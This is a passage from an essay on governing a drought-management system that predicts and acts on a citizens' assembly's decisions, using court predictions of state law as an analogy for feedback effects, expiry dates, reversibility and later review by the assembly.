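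The 100 members of the drought assembly could meet the second condition in a few afternoons. Meeting it would be much harder for the residents outside the assembly, who also lose water. Luo and colleagues would count any difference between the model and what a community reports about itself as a failure of the model. That presumption is sensible when officials have ignored a neighbourhood for years. But people can also be wrong about how they would behave, so a difference should at least start an inquiry.

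### When acting on a prediction changes the group

Auditors assume that the group would have given the same answer without the system, but acting on a prediction can change the opinion it was meant to forecast. Suppose 48 members of the assembly support "industry first", and the city announces a prediction that 54 do. If six opponents decide to go along with the apparent majority, the prediction comes true, and auditors will later record it as a success. Conversely, if 54 members do support the plan but ten of them stay home because the result seems certain, the plan loses 46 to 44.

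Clerkin's figures may reflect this effect. When a state court confirmed a federal prediction, the federal judges may have forecast well, or the state judges may have read the federal opinion and found it persuasive. An assembly can reduce the problem by having members vote on audited cases before they learn what the system predicted. But it can't hide what the valves did, and residents who have gone three summers without restrictions may come to see that as their right.

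People also adjust their behaviour to a predictor. For sixteen years, federal and Florida courts applied different rules on which state's law governed a contract, because federal courts followed a guess about Florida law that Florida's highest court later rejected. A litigant could, at least in theory, choose the court with the more favourable rule. A refinery that knew how the drought system decided at night could similarly schedule its heaviest water use for when no human delegate was on duty.

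Acting on a prediction can also remove the chance to see what the group would have decided. Once the system has closed the valves and the repair is over, the assembly has little reason to discuss the case. If the system refers only low-confidence cases to the assembly, nobody will discover the mistakes it makes with high confidence. And if the builder adds predicted decisions to the training data, they will soon far outnumber the real ones. With 20 real decisions and 2,000 predicted ones a year, 99 per cent of the new data would be the model's own output.

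Luo and colleagues warn about the same thing in government. Once an imperfect simulation enters the policy record, officials can come to treat it as an established baseline and calibrate later models against it. Similarly, a federal appeals court predicted in 2009 that Pennsylvania would adopt a new set of rules on accidents and injuries, and kept applying that prediction until the state's highest court explicitly declined to adopt the rules in 2014. The drought system should therefore label every verdict in its records as actual or predicted, and its builder should train it only on the actual ones.

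A group that rarely makes decisions also gets out of practice. New members of the drought assembly might serve a whole term without hearing an engineer explain the pumps, and then have to take over in an emergency that the model couldn't handle. The assembly could set a minimum number of real decisions each year, including some that the system could easily have predicted. Audited cases can count towards that number if members get a proper briefing and discussion.

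### Expiry dates, reversible actions and later votes

Some of these problems are smaller if predicted verdicts don't set precedents. *The Foreshadow Docket* asks whether one judicial guess should ever bind a later one, and coins the name "stare divinatis" for this, after *stare decisis*, the principle that courts follow their past decisions. A stand-in should not treat its predicted verdict on one pump failure as a precedent for the next. It should make a fresh prediction from what the members have actually said and decided.

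A group's actual decisions also become weaker evidence as they age. In Clerkin's cases, federal judges predicted how state courts would rule, and among the arguments they used most, the age of the state's earlier decision had the best record. State courts later confirmed 57 per cent of the predictions that relied on it, even counting unanswered ones as failures. The sample is small, but it makes sense to give a ten-year-old vote less weight than one from last spring.

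Each action can have an end date, as the mandate does. The valve setting for the pump failure might lapse after 24 hours unless a human delegate renews it, and after a week unless the members renew it. As with the mandate, a new prediction must not be enough to renew the setting. The city also has to decide in advance what position the valves should be in after a setting lapses.

Whether to ask the group also depends on how long the action lasts. Suppose the $1 million error would cost $100,000 on the first night and $900,000 over the following weeks. Acting on the prediction for one night has an expected cost of $10,000, but keeping the same setting for the remaining weeks has an expected cost of $90,000, more than the $80,000 it costs to ask. The system should therefore act at 2 a.m., and the city should call a meeting the next day.

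This works only if the first night's action leaves the later choice open. Cutting a refinery's supply by a fifth for six hours may leave it open, but forcing the refinery to shut down may not if restarting takes weeks. When two plans have similar predicted support, the system should choose the one that is easier to undo. A city can also partly reverse some losses by paying compensation, which the court that guessed wrong never gave the owner of the stolen painting.

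At its next meeting, the assembly can vote on what the system did in its name. Because there are too many valve settings to review them all, it could discuss the serious ones, a random sample of the rest and any that five members ask to see. If the assembly rejects a decision, the city should reverse whatever it still can, compensate those who lost by the decision and record the prediction as an error. Approval is weaker evidence that a prediction was right than rejection is that it was wrong, since members may approve a decision just to avoid the expense of undoing it.

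Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement, because a state court that never receives a suitable case can't object to a federal court's prediction. Shaull described the states' lack of response to most federal predictions as implicit acquiescence, and used it to argue that federal courts should keep predicting state law. An assembly with a full agenda is in much the same position as a state court without a suitable case, so any setting that its members don't get round to approving should lapse on schedule.
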